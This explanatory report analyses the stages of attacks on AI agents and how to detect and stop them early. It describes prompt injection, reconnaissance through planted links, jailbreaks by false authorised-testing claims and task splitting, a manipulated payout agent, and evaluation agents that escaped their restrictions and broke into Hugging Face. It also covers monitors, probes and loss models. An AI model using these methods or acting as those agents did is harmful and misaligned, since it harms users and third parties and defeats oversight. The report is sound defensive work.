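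In the paper's example, a user asks why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 in children. On the attacker's site, the agent chooses a reference on biological mechanisms over one on clinical outcomes. The next page divides biological mechanisms into narrower topics, and the agent chooses immune response. The attacker learns part of the question from these choices without seeing any of its text.

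This gradual narrowing matters because a single page can't distinguish many possibilities. With four options, the attacker correctly inferred the agent's interest in 93.8% of the trials that produced a signal. With sixteen, accuracy fell to 50%. The researchers' program, SNOOP, therefore starts with broad subjects and moves to narrower ones. It goes back a level when the agent stops responding as expected, and it saves its progress in case the agent returns later.

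Liang and colleagues tested four agents, each with three different models, on 500 StackExchange questions and 378 conversational turns from 26 invented users. SNOOP got a usable series of choices from 94% of the questions and 83% of the turns. The researchers scored its inferences with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if the program misses true facts or adds false ones. Where there was a usable series, SNOOP averaged 0.89 on the concepts in the questions and 0.80 on personal facts about the invented users, such as where they lived and whether they had a job. When the researchers replaced one agent's choices with random ones, the score for concepts fell from about 0.8 to 0.1, so the information came from the choices and not from lucky guesses.

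Four existing defences against prompt injection lowered the scores by no more than 0.03. They detect malicious instructions, actions that don't fit the task or sensitive data leaving the system, but following a relevant link is normal behaviour. The researchers' defence downloads every linked page and lets the agent choose among the local copies, so the website's operator can't see which one it chose. This cut both average scores to 0.39, but the agents fetched more than four times as many pages.

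The test conditions favoured the attacker. The agents used a saved copy of part of the web, and the researchers added their link to about 2,600 pages that agents had opened early in trial runs. A real attacker would have to get a link onto a page that the victim's agent happens to read. SNOOP reveals what the user wants and who they are, which could help an attacker write a more convincing message to the user or decide whether the user is worth attacking. The attacker would still need another way to find out which tools the agent has.

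### Where these techniques appear in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal. The "Reconnaissance" category covers gathering information to plan a future attack, while learning about a system from the inside falls under "Discovery". Most of what Schneier and colleagues call reconnaissance therefore belongs under Discovery in ATLAS.

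The main entry is Discover AI Agent Configuration, which MITRE added in September 2025. It covers both reading an agent's settings and asking the agent what tools it has. Four narrower entries deal with particular kinds of information:

- **Embedded Knowledge:** the data sources the agent can reach.
- **Tool Definitions:** the agent's tools, which may reveal both valuable data and a way to send it out.
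- **Activation Triggers:** the events that start the agent, such as an incoming email.
- **Call Chains:** paths through the software from a user's input or the model's output to a function that runs code. MITRE added this entry in March 2026.

The shop chatbot's questions fit the entries for data sources, and JAW's tests fit those for tools and triggers. Asking a public assistant about its abilities is harder to classify. ATLAS puts it under Discovery, which follows a break-in, but a customer can ask a chatbot what it can do without breaking in. OpenClaw also puts it under Discovery, but gives it the number of a different technique, which covers access to a model through its API. SNOOP fits the configuration entries poorly because it exposes information about the user rather than the agent's settings.

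### When an attacker doesn't need to look around

Schneier and colleagues consider reconnaissance optional, because attackers often write a prompt for one known product and plan every step in advance. The researchers expect reconnaissance to be most useful when the attacker doesn't know which application will read the prompt, for example with a prompt planted on a website that many different agents might visit.

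Cohen and colleagues demonstrated both situations. Before the shop chatbot, they attacked an email assistant whose design the attacker already knew. The assistant drafted replies, checked whether each draft was safe and rewrote any that failed. The attacker sent an email that made every draft, including the rewritten ones, discuss US politics, which the check rejected. The assistant kept checking and rewriting endlessly, which ran up costs, and never answered the user. The attacker didn't need to ask about tools or data, having planned the attack around this loop.

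Information about what an agent can do is often public. Product documentation may list the agent's tools, and some projects publish its configuration. *AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS, describes attackers collecting public files that contain an agent's instructions, tools and sometimes passwords. Another ATLAS entry, from April 2026, covers searches of public code repositories. Neither kind of search appears in the agent's session records.

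An attacker can also rehearse on their own copy of the agent, and Fendley and colleagues did something similar on a large scale. For the GitHub tests, JAW copied each project into a private repository and replaced the real access keys with fake ones. Because the workflows were public, the copies had the same triggers, instructions and tool restrictions as the originals. JAW's calls could be blocked and its attempts could fail there without the projects' owners seeing.

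In rehearsal, running a workflow to trace its prompt and test its tools took about eight minutes on average and cost $0.62 in model fees. Of the workflows that reached the last stage, in which JAW refines its attack text, 90% finished within an hour. MITRE notes that defenders have difficulty countering preparations an attacker makes offline.

However, a fresh copy of the product doesn't include the folder names, approval rules or connected accounts of the clerk's firm. An attacker can sometimes work around this with a general instruction, such as telling the assistant to search everywhere for payroll records. If the attack depends on a detail specific to the firm, the attacker has to learn it from the firm's documents or staff, or have the agent look for it during the attack.

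## How often do these stages appear in real attacks?

Public accounts of attacks on AI agents include many jailbreaks and almost no reconnaissance. The most useful count comes from *The Promptware Kill Chain*, in which Schneier and colleagues broke 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 into stages. The count shows which stages people have documented, but it can't give a rate for attacks in general because nobody knows how many took place in that time.

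### The review of 36 cases

Schneier and colleagues variously describe their cases as "prominent", "popular" and "documented", but don't say how they searched for cases or decided which to include. Most of the cases are demonstrations by academics or security firms. One researcher, Johann Rehberger, produced 12 of the 36, and three more come from earlier work by Nassi, a co-author of the review. Researchers publish their successes, while a company that has lost data may prefer not to disclose it. The newsletter article *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* points out that breaches of AI systems can stay out of public view, and that most firms aren't looking for them.

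The cases break down as follows:

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 |

The total of 22 attacks with four or more stages differs from the figures elsewhere in the review, which are "at least twenty-one" in the abstract and "at least fifteen" in the introduction. Fifteen matches the number of cases from 2025 and January 2026 alone.

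The average attack grew from 2.7 stages in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 in the last period. Most of that growth came in the first step, which rests on only three cases from 2023. Counting each stage separately shows where the growth came from:

| Stage | 2023 (3 cases) | 2024 (12 cases) | 2025 to January 2026 (21 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| Jailbreak or bypassed control | 2 | 11 | 20 | 33 |
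| Reconnaissance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Command and control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |

Persistence and lateral movement account for nearly all of the rise in the average number of stages. Without them, the average would have stayed at about three throughout. This fits with the products gaining long-term memory and connections to other software over the same period.

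The review also counts persistence generously. In nine of the 17 cases, the attacker's text simply stayed in an email, document or message that the assistant might retrieve again. If those nine didn't count as persistence, the number of attacks with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17. The trend towards longer attacks would remain, but it would be weaker.

### Many jailbreaks, one case of reconnaissance

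The 33 entries for the jailbreak stage cover more than jailbreaks in the usual sense. Only four mention role-play or disguised instructions. In ten, the attacker told the model to override its instructions, and 13 record only that the attack got around a control or an approval step. The other six vary, and include tools running automatically. EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, is included because Copilot automatically mixed retrieved email into the model's context. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* classes the same attack as capability abuse, which needs no jailbreak. A detector that looks for jailbreak wording could therefore have caught fewer than 33 of these attacks.

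The review coded only one of the 36 prompts as reconnaissance, meaning that it investigated the agent's situation before acting. That prompt comes from a 2024 laboratory demonstration in which Nassi and two colleagues attacked the shop chatbot. Even a perfect reconnaissance detector monitoring the victims' sessions would have caught at most one of these attacks. Schneier and colleagues also found no existing defence aimed at this stage.

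The main reason is that most of the attackers wrote their prompts in advance for a product they already knew. For example, in ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, researchers found that a domain on the product's list of trusted addresses had expired, bought it for $5 and used it to receive customer data. Because they found the domain before writing the prompt that stole the data, they could include it from the start.

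The way people report attacks also hides reconnaissance. A researcher may spend days testing a product in their own account and then publish only the prompt that worked. Someone who asks a company's agent about its tools and then loses interest leaves no incident to report. The count of one in 36 is therefore a poor measure of how often people probe agents, but it does suggest that successful attackers of well-known products seldom need to probe them in the victim's session. Outsiders have less to study in advance when a firm has built its own agent, and the review contains few attacks on such agents.

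### Freysa

Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency fund in a public game that opened on 22 November 2024. Its instructions were never to release the money, and players paid to send it messages to persuade it otherwise. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, the price rose by 0.78% with each message, and 70% of the fees went into the prize. After 195 players had sent 482 messages, one of them won $47,316. Schneier and colleagues consider this the first real-world financial impact of promptware, although the players were competing for the money under the game's rules.

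The players did not need to probe the agent. Willison notes in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could inspect its system prompt and source code, which made the game a fairer test than one with hidden instructions. Players could learn from the code which tool released the money, so they only had to find an argument for using it. One posed as a security auditor, and another told Freysa that paying out would build trust between humans and machines. The winner falsely told the agent that the payout tool was for accepting incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. The agent called the tool and released the whole fund.

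On an ordinary service, hundreds of failed attempts to trigger one forbidden payment would be a strong warning. Freysa's came from many players, who sent an average of about 2.5 messages each, so a limit on repeated attempts per account might have caught few of them. The operator could have seen the pattern by pooling messages from all the players. We can't tell from Freysa how many false alarms this check would raise, because every player was trying to get the money and there were no harmless customers to compare them with.

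The winning exchange gave almost no warning, since the payment followed directly from the message. A simple check on the tool call could still have stopped the payment. The agent had an absolute rule against paying out, which ordinary code could have enforced without judging anyone's argument, though the game would then have been impossible to win.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In Freysa's case, outsiders turned an agent against its operator. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the other setting, in which the user turns an agent against third parties. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of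 the intrusions succeeded.

After choosing the targets, the attackers used two methods to jailbreak Claude. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and said that Claude was helping with defensive tests. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a server or checking a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the copies could not see the wider plan.

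Claude then carried out reconnaissance on the victims' networks, working on several targets at once. It catalogued servers, studied how each organisation's login systems worked and looked for weaknesses. In one successful intrusion, it mapped an entire internal network and picked out the databases. People then reviewed the findings and decided whether to go on to exploitation. In Anthropic's example, Claude worked for one to four hours, from the first scan to a survey of the services inside the breached network, while the human operator worked for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work overall.

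Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025. The role-play had let the attackers go unnoticed long enough to launch their campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any person could type. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the victims.

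Several signs of the attack were available before the thefts. The attackers' software sent scanning tasks against many unrelated organisations, at machine speed, from accounts whose users claimed to be running authorised tests. A real security firm might produce some of this traffic too, so the claim and the scanning would each be weak evidence alone. A human also had to approve the move from scanning to exploitation, which created a natural point to intervene. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began or how many targets its bans protected, so we can't tell how early it detected the attack, only that some organisations had already lost data.

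The targets also had a chance to notice the attack, because the attackers relied mainly on standard open-source testing tools, including network scanners, and an organisation's own security systems may recognise that traffic. Claude sometimes gave the attackers false information, such as passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a discovery, and having to check its results slowed them down.

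Counting attack techniques would not have singled out the espionage group. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified the activity using ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of attacks on computer systems. The group used 30 techniques, against a median of 16, but several accounts that the researchers rated low-risk used more. The group stood out for the software that linked the techniques and let Claude decide what to do next.

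The same data suggest that live operations of this kind were uncommon. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used Claude to develop malware or other attack tools, but only 6.5% used it to move through a victim's network. Searches for user accounts on target systems became 8.9% more frequent between the first and second halves of the year, which suggests a gradual shift towards live operations. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so these figures don't cover all misuse. They also don't show how many users jailbroke Claude, because ATT&CK covers only what attackers do to their targets.

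### Scanning of AI deployments

Attackers also look for AI systems before they start a session with an agent. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, runs decoy servers that imitate Ollama, a program for hosting language models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, these servers recorded 91,403 attack sessions. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of them (88%) over eleven days starting on 28 December.

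The software at those addresses tried at least 73 model endpoints, the URLs where programs send requests to a model. It used request formats from OpenAI and Google and asked for models from all the major developers. GreyNoise thinks the aim was to find badly configured proxy servers that would give strangers access to paid models. The messages were deliberately harmless. The most common was "hi", and others asked how many states the United States has or which model was replying. Any answer would show that the endpoint worked, and the wording might identify the model.

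These questions contain little that a filter for suspicious prompts would flag. *Threat Actors Are Already Scanning For Your AI Deployments and Middleware*, by security researchers at Zenity Labs, warns that searching logs for the exact questions would probably produce many false alarms. The pattern of requests is more useful, because few legitimate users try dozens of models in quick succession. GreyNoise recommends an alert for that behaviour. It had also already seen attempts from both addresses to exploit more than 200 known software flaws, which was another clue.

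GreyNoise also recorded a smaller campaign that tried to make servers contact an outside address, which would confirm that an attacker could control their outgoing requests. The attacks came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, and 99% of them shared one software fingerprint. Although this technical evidence is unusually clear, GreyNoise and Zenity Labs disagree about intent. GreyNoise attributes the campaign to security researchers or bug bounty hunters, while Zenity Labs thinks hostile actors are more likely. Anyone who tests a detector on recorded traffic has to decide whether such cases count as hostile before counting false alarms.

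This scanning resembles the first phase of the Lockheed Martin chain. It shows that reconnaissance of AI systems happens on a large scale, but not that attackers question agents about their tools after a jailbreak. The decoys also had no real company behind them, so GreyNoise couldn't observe how many scans would have led to a serious attack.

### Incidents from 2026

Much of the public record still consists of demonstrations by researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers four attacks on agents from a ten-day period in July, all by research teams. But a few criminal cases are now documented in enough detail to show the order of events. The best documented appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

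A Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020, broke into hotel booking and financial platforms before turning to AI companies. The attacker planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test environment, and the environment exposed the credentials it held, including working keys to several developers' models. The attacker then switched to those keys to run further attacks. The attacker used the same approach, with small changes for each target, against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to reach it failed.

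The attacker's agents searched each target for weaknesses and re-tested any access they found, while the planted instructions caused the vendor's agent system to act against its owner. Anthropic describes no series of refusals or questions about tools inside the test environment. The injection appears to have led straight to the credentials, so a jailbreak or reconnaissance detector there would have had little to recognise.

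Defenders had a better chance of detecting these attacks because the attacker reused one route that worked, as the intruders did in Hutchins and colleagues' example. A warning from the first victim could have helped the other companies. The stolen keys made detection harder for the model developers, because requests made with them appeared to come from the legitimate customer. Anthropic also found several other attackers using prompt injection to steal keys from services built on LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to different models. The published account of these thefts is too brief to show whether any probing came first.

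In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency announced the country's first personal data breach by an AI agent. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agent scanned files, found a way to log in, searched the application for flaws, and then changed personal data and opened invoices. The agent therefore did reconnaissance both before and after the break-in. No jailbreak was confirmed, but an outside security executive inferred that someone must have got around the model's safeguards. The agency had not yet investigated the breach in detail, and its statement gave no times, so the length of any warning is unknown.

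The timing is clearer in an incident with no human attacker. In July 2026, agents working on an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Willison places reconnaissance after the agents set up a control channel and before they gained higher privileges and copied data. The agents reached the public internet on 8 July, found exposed credentials there, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July. If a monitor had recognised the initial escape, there would have been about three days to stop the agents before they compromised Hugging Face.

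## What is gained by stopping an attack early?

An agent that has accepted a jailbreak but not yet called a tool has harmed nobody. Stopping the attack at that point prevents all the harm the agent's later actions would cause, much of which is hard or impossible to undo. The benefit is smaller if a later check would have caught the attack anyway, and there is no benefit if nobody acts on the alarm in time.

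### What the later stages add

Suppose the clerk's firm notices the attack just after the assistant has listed its tools and folders. Someone ends the session and deletes the email, and the firm has lost a few minutes of work.

If an assistant has already saved an attacker's instructions in its long-term memory, the firm has to find them and review every session since they were saved. In SpAIware, a 2024 demonstration that Schneier and colleagues reviewed, a web page planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and the data theft continued across conversations.

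The clean-up is even larger if the injection spreads. Once the assistant has copied the passage into its replies, one injection can compromise many other assistants, and some of them may belong to other firms, where the clerk's employer can't delete anything.

The final action of an attack is often irreversible. For example, nobody can recall payroll records that have reached a stranger. An attack can also move out of a monitor's view. In at least two of the 36 cases that Schneier and colleagues reviewed, planted text got an agent to run the attacker's code, and ordinary malware then took over the machine. The attacker then no longer needed the model, so a check on the agent's prompts and tool calls would have found nothing more.

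### A model of expected loss

A simple model shows how early and late checks combine:

expected loss = sum over all stages of (loss at that stage × chance that no check so far has stopped the attack)

Take an attack with four stages and invented losses of 0 for the jailbreak, 1 for reconnaissance, 20 for persistence and 100 for the final action. A late check examines the last tool call just before it runs and stops 90% of attacks. An early check stops 60% of attacks at the jailbreak. The table shows the expected loss at each stage after the jailbreak:

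| Checks in place | Reconnaissance | Persistence | Final action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 | 100 | 121 |
| Early check only | 0.4 | 8 | 40 | 48.4 |
| Late check only | 1 | 20 | 10 | 31 |
| Both, with overlapping misses | 0.4 | 8 | 10 | 18.4 |
| Both, with independent misses | 0.4 | 8 | 4 | 12.4 |

On its own, the early check does worse than the late one. It would do better only if it stopped more than 74% of attacks, because the share it misses, multiplied by 121, must be below 31. A firm that replaced its late check with an early one would therefore be worse off.

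Adding the early check to the late one lowers the total from 31 to 18.4, even if the early check also misses every attack that the late one misses. This reduction of 12.6 is 60% of the 21 units lost during reconnaissance and persistence, which the late check can't prevent because it runs after those stages. If the two checks miss attacks independently, the early check also catches 60% of the attacks that the late one misses, and the total falls by another 6.

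Pairs of checks will often fall between these two cases. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will tend to miss the same attacks, while a text classifier and a rule about outgoing mail will share fewer misses. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, so that an attacker has to get past all of them.

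The model covers only one agent. If an attack spreads, stopping it early also protects the assistants it would have reached, while a check that runs just before the final theft does not slow the spread. Suppose each infected assistant sends the message to two others. If an early check stops 60% of the copies, each infection leads to 0.8 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out. If it stops only 40%, the average is 1.2 and the outbreak grows. But copies of one message are nearly identical, and a check that misses the first will probably miss the rest, so it may stop some worms completely and others hardly at all.

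### Whether there is time to respond

An alarm prevents a loss only if:

detection time + response time < time until the next harmful stage

A check built into the agent's loop can finish before each tool call runs, because the code can hold the call until the check is done. This delays every call. A check that reads logs afterwards, or that needs a person's decision, may finish too late to stop the attack.

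The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) measures how long intruders in company networks take to move from the first system they access to another, which it calls "breakout time". For criminal groups, this averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of breaking in. ReliaQuest, another security firm, found a similar average of 34 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026). The fastest data theft ReliaQuest recorded took six minutes, down from almost four and a half hours the year before.

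*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a larger change, based on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Some criminals break in and then hand their access to a second group, which may deploy ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the 22 seconds is how soon the second group could act, which may be well before it does any damage. Handovers appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher advises security teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent and to remove the intruder before the second group starts work.

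Detection can be much slower than the attack. Mandiant's median "dwell time", how long an intruder is present before anyone notices, rose from 11 days to 14 in the same year. These companies all sell security services and see mainly their own customers' incidents, so their averages may not hold for other organisations. The averages are also for network intrusions, whereas a hijacked assistant can go from reading an email to sending a file in a few tool calls.

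An intrusion on 10 May 2026 shows how much the timing of an alarm matters. Clark (2026) documented it for the security company Sysdig in *AI agent at the wheel*. An attacker entered an exposed server through a known flaw and used an AI agent for later steps. The search for credentials began 30 seconds after the first connection. More than an hour later, the attacker used a stolen cloud key. Four minutes after that, the agent logged in to a second server and copied an internal database in less than two minutes.

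*Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026) gives Sysdig's target for responding to cloud attacks as five seconds to detect an attack, five minutes to assess it and five minutes to respond, just over ten minutes in total. A team that met this target after an alarm on the credential search would have finished about 52 minutes before the attacker used the stolen key. If the alarm had come at the key's first use, the team would have finished four minutes after the database was gone.

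The hour's pause was lucky for a defender, and other attacks have left less time. Morin describes an AI-assisted intrusion in which the attacker gained administrator privileges in eight minutes, less than the target allows for a full response. In another attack, an agent diagnosed a failed login and retried with a correction within 31 seconds, so a failed step may give a defender very little time.

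People also have to act on the alarm. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a security evaluation whose agents were using a software package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, and OpenAI didn't take the server offline until 5 July.

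Stopping the June run might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because the evaluations resumed on 7 July and the agents then escaped through a different flaw. It could still have cut short more than a week of unauthorised control over the package server, while interrupting only one evaluation. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

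### Matching the response to the evidence

Early evidence of an attack tends to be weaker than late evidence. An assistant that lists folders may be looking for a file the clerk wants, while one that is about to mail the payroll records to an unknown address leaves much less doubt. A defender who can only respond by shutting the agent down has to wait for strong evidence, and by then some of the harm may have happened.

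A graded response avoids this by starting with measures that cost little and are easy to reverse:

| Response | What it can prevent | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log the session in more detail | Nothing directly, but it makes later alarms easier to judge | Storage, and some loss of privacy |
| Restrict tools, such as outgoing mail and memory | Theft and persistence through those tools | Some tasks fail until someone restores the tools |
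| Ask a person to approve the next risky call | That call, if the person recognises the problem | A delay and an interruption |
| Revoke credentials | Further use of those keys, even outside the session | Other work that depends on them stops |
| Stop the session | Any further action in that session | The user loses the task in progress |

The right order for these measures depends on the agent. Revoking a temporary key that only one session uses may disrupt almost nothing, while revoking a key that runs a firm's payment system could stop business for the day. A serious alarm may require several measures, because stopping a session doesn't remove a planted note or revoke a stolen key.

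The loss model gives a rough rule for choosing among them. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, a response is worthwhile when:

p × loss avoided > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose only one early alarm in 25 is real, which can easily happen when attacks are rare. Without a late check, a response that ends the attack at the jailbreak avoids a loss of 121 units, so it is worth using if each of the 24 false alarms causes a loss of less than about 5 units. With a late check, the expected loss from the attack is already down to 31, so that limit falls to about 1.3. A weak alarm can therefore justify holding outgoing mail for a few minutes even when it can't justify shutting down the assistant. The assistant can keep summarising messages during the hold, and the clerk may not notice any difference.

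Combining weak signals can also justify a stronger response. SANS, a security training organisation, says that reconnaissance in the Hugging Face intrusion appeared as low-confidence probes, none of which was enough on its own to prompt escalation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found the intrusion by correlating signals that language models had helped separate from everyday noise.

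Suppose one session in 1,000 is an attack, and three signs are each five times as common in attacks as in harmless sessions. If the signs are otherwise unrelated, finding all three multiplies the odds of an attack by 125, which raises the probability to about one in nine. Signs that often occur together in ordinary work would raise it less. But waiting for all three takes time, and Hugging Face's attacker spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

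Graded responses should still limit how often they involve a person. A later CrowdStrike (2026) report found that activity by AI agents produced 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity did, which made malicious behaviour harder to pick out. Schneier and colleagues note that user confirmation reduces risk but is still subject to human error. If the clerk has to approve every third action, they may stop reading the requests. Automatic measures that expire after a few minutes require less attention from people. Few alarms justify a shutdown, but SANS recommends deciding beforehand who may order one so that responders don't have to seek permission during the attack.

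### Attacks that skip or combine stages

The model assumes that every attack goes through all four stages, but many don't. Suppose a third of attacks are capability abuse, which needs no jailbreak. An early check that stops 60% of the others then stops only 40% overall. Combined with the late check, it leaves an expected loss of 18.6 if the two checks miss attacks independently, compared with 12.4 when every attack includes a jailbreak. That is still less than the 31 left by the late check alone.

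Detecting reconnaissance is a much less dependable way to stop attacks on well-known products. Schneier and colleagues found reconnaissance in only one of their 36 cases. If that share held generally, a perfect detector that stopped attacks just after reconnaissance would reduce the loss remaining after the late check from 31 to only about 30.2. The detector would help more against an attacker who doesn't know the agent, or one who uses an agent to explore other people's networks, as the espionage group did with Claude Code.

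Attackers can also combine stages. The shop chatbot's model went from jailbreak to harmful command in a single reply, so no person could have intervened. Software could still have checked the message before the model read it, or the database command before it ran. The passage in the clerk's email also combines stages, but it can save a note, copy itself to colleagues and mail out the payroll file only if the assistant calls a tool each time, and the code that runs the loop can check every call.

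Early checks against combined attacks therefore have to be automatic and examine the incoming text or the model's reply, without waiting for a suspicious pattern of behaviour to develop over several steps.

### Fixed limits that need no detection

Some defences, such as read-only access to the shop's database, work without recognising an attack. Read-only access is an example of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data that its current task needs. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent draws up its full plan from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text. The software then holds the agent to that plan, so an email it opens along the way can't add a new tool call.

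Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, tested a design of this kind. It divides the agent into one part that handles trusted data and can use sensitive tools, and another that reads untrusted data and has few privileges. The trusted part sees only a reference number in place of the untrusted text, and further rules control where that text may go. No attacks succeeded on either of two public test sets, AgentDojo and the operating-system tasks from AgentBench.

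The researchers also measured how often the agent finished a task without the attack succeeding. On AgentDojo, this rate rose from 27.84% for an ordinary agent to 55.67% for the protected one, and on the operating-system tasks it rose from 2.63% to 67.79%. The protected agent still failed about 44% of the AgentDojo tasks, but some of those failures probably had nothing to do with the limits, since agents also fail when nobody is attacking them.

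In the loss model, a fixed limit can remove the loss at one stage for every attack. If the clerk's assistant couldn't write to its memory, there would be no 20-unit loss from persistence, and the total with only the late check would fall from 31 to 11. Adding the early check would then reduce it to 4.4 if the two checks missed attacks independently, but only to 10.4 if the early check missed every attack that the late check missed. Good fixed limits therefore reduce the value of early detection, and a firm that can apply them cheaply should usually do so first.

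The limits make an assistant less useful. One without memory forgets how the clerk likes the morning summary, and one that must follow a fixed plan can't change course when a message contains something unexpected. Schneier and colleagues rate the effect on usability as medium for plan-then-execute and for restricting tools step by step, and as high for sandboxing, which runs the agent's actions in a closed environment. They expect a classifier that screens incoming text to have little effect on what the agent can do, but developers have to keep updating it as attacks change.

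Fixed limits also miss some attacks. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to search for news and email a summary to someone. Plan-then-execute allows both steps because they are in the plan, but a malicious web page can still put a phishing link in the summary. Schneier and colleagues note that planted instructions can also get around the plan if they take effect only after the user's next message, because the action then falls under a later request. In both cases, a check on the incoming text might catch these attacks.

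Detection and fixed limits can also support each other. When software refuses a forbidden tool call, it prevents the harm and records the attempt. One refused call may be an ordinary error, but several in a row could justify restricting the agent further. Schneier and colleagues recommend assuming that some injections will get through and defending every later stage, both by limiting what the agent may do and by countering jailbreaks and reconnaissance.

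Least privilege gives much less protection when the attacker is the agent's own user. The espionage group chose Claude's tasks and supplied its own scanning tools, so Anthropic couldn't restrict the agent to what an honest version of the job would need. A company in that position can refuse whole categories of security work, even for legitimate testers, or try to recognise the misuse while the attacker is still exploring.

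## How reliably can jailbreaks be detected as they happen?

In the strongest published result for an agent, a check caught 93% of the harmful steps in recorded sessions and flagged about one in 180 ordinary coding sessions. It covers only attacks in which the agent's own user wants help breaking into computers. Checks for instructions planted in an email or web page have done well mainly against fixed sets of attacks, and some combinations of these checks leave the agent almost unable to work.

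### What each check reads

Hong and colleagues' survey, *SoK*, sorts detectors by whether they examine the model's input, its output or its internal state.

An input classifier is usually a small language model trained to score each incoming text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). It runs before the main model answers, so it can stop an attack before the agent acts. But it scores only the request, and a request split into innocent-looking pieces may show little sign of harm until the main model starts putting them together.

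An output classifier scores the model's answer as the model writes it, updating the score with each token (a word or part of a word). If the score passes a set threshold, the software cuts the answer off. An exchange classifier works the same way but scores the answer together with the request. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains why: an answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless by itself, but much less so beside a request that made the phrase a code for chemicals.

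A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed h, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The earlier *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that probes performed about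 as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. A firm that rents a model over the internet normally can't see its activations, so probes are mostly useful to the company that serves the model.

A judge is a general-purpose language model that reads a text and a written policy and decides whether the text breaks the policy. Changing the policy means editing a few sentences instead of training a new classifier. But the judge has to read everything it checks, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a judge as capable as the model it monitors could double the running cost.

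Most of these checks produce a score, and whoever runs them chooses the threshold that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless work, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

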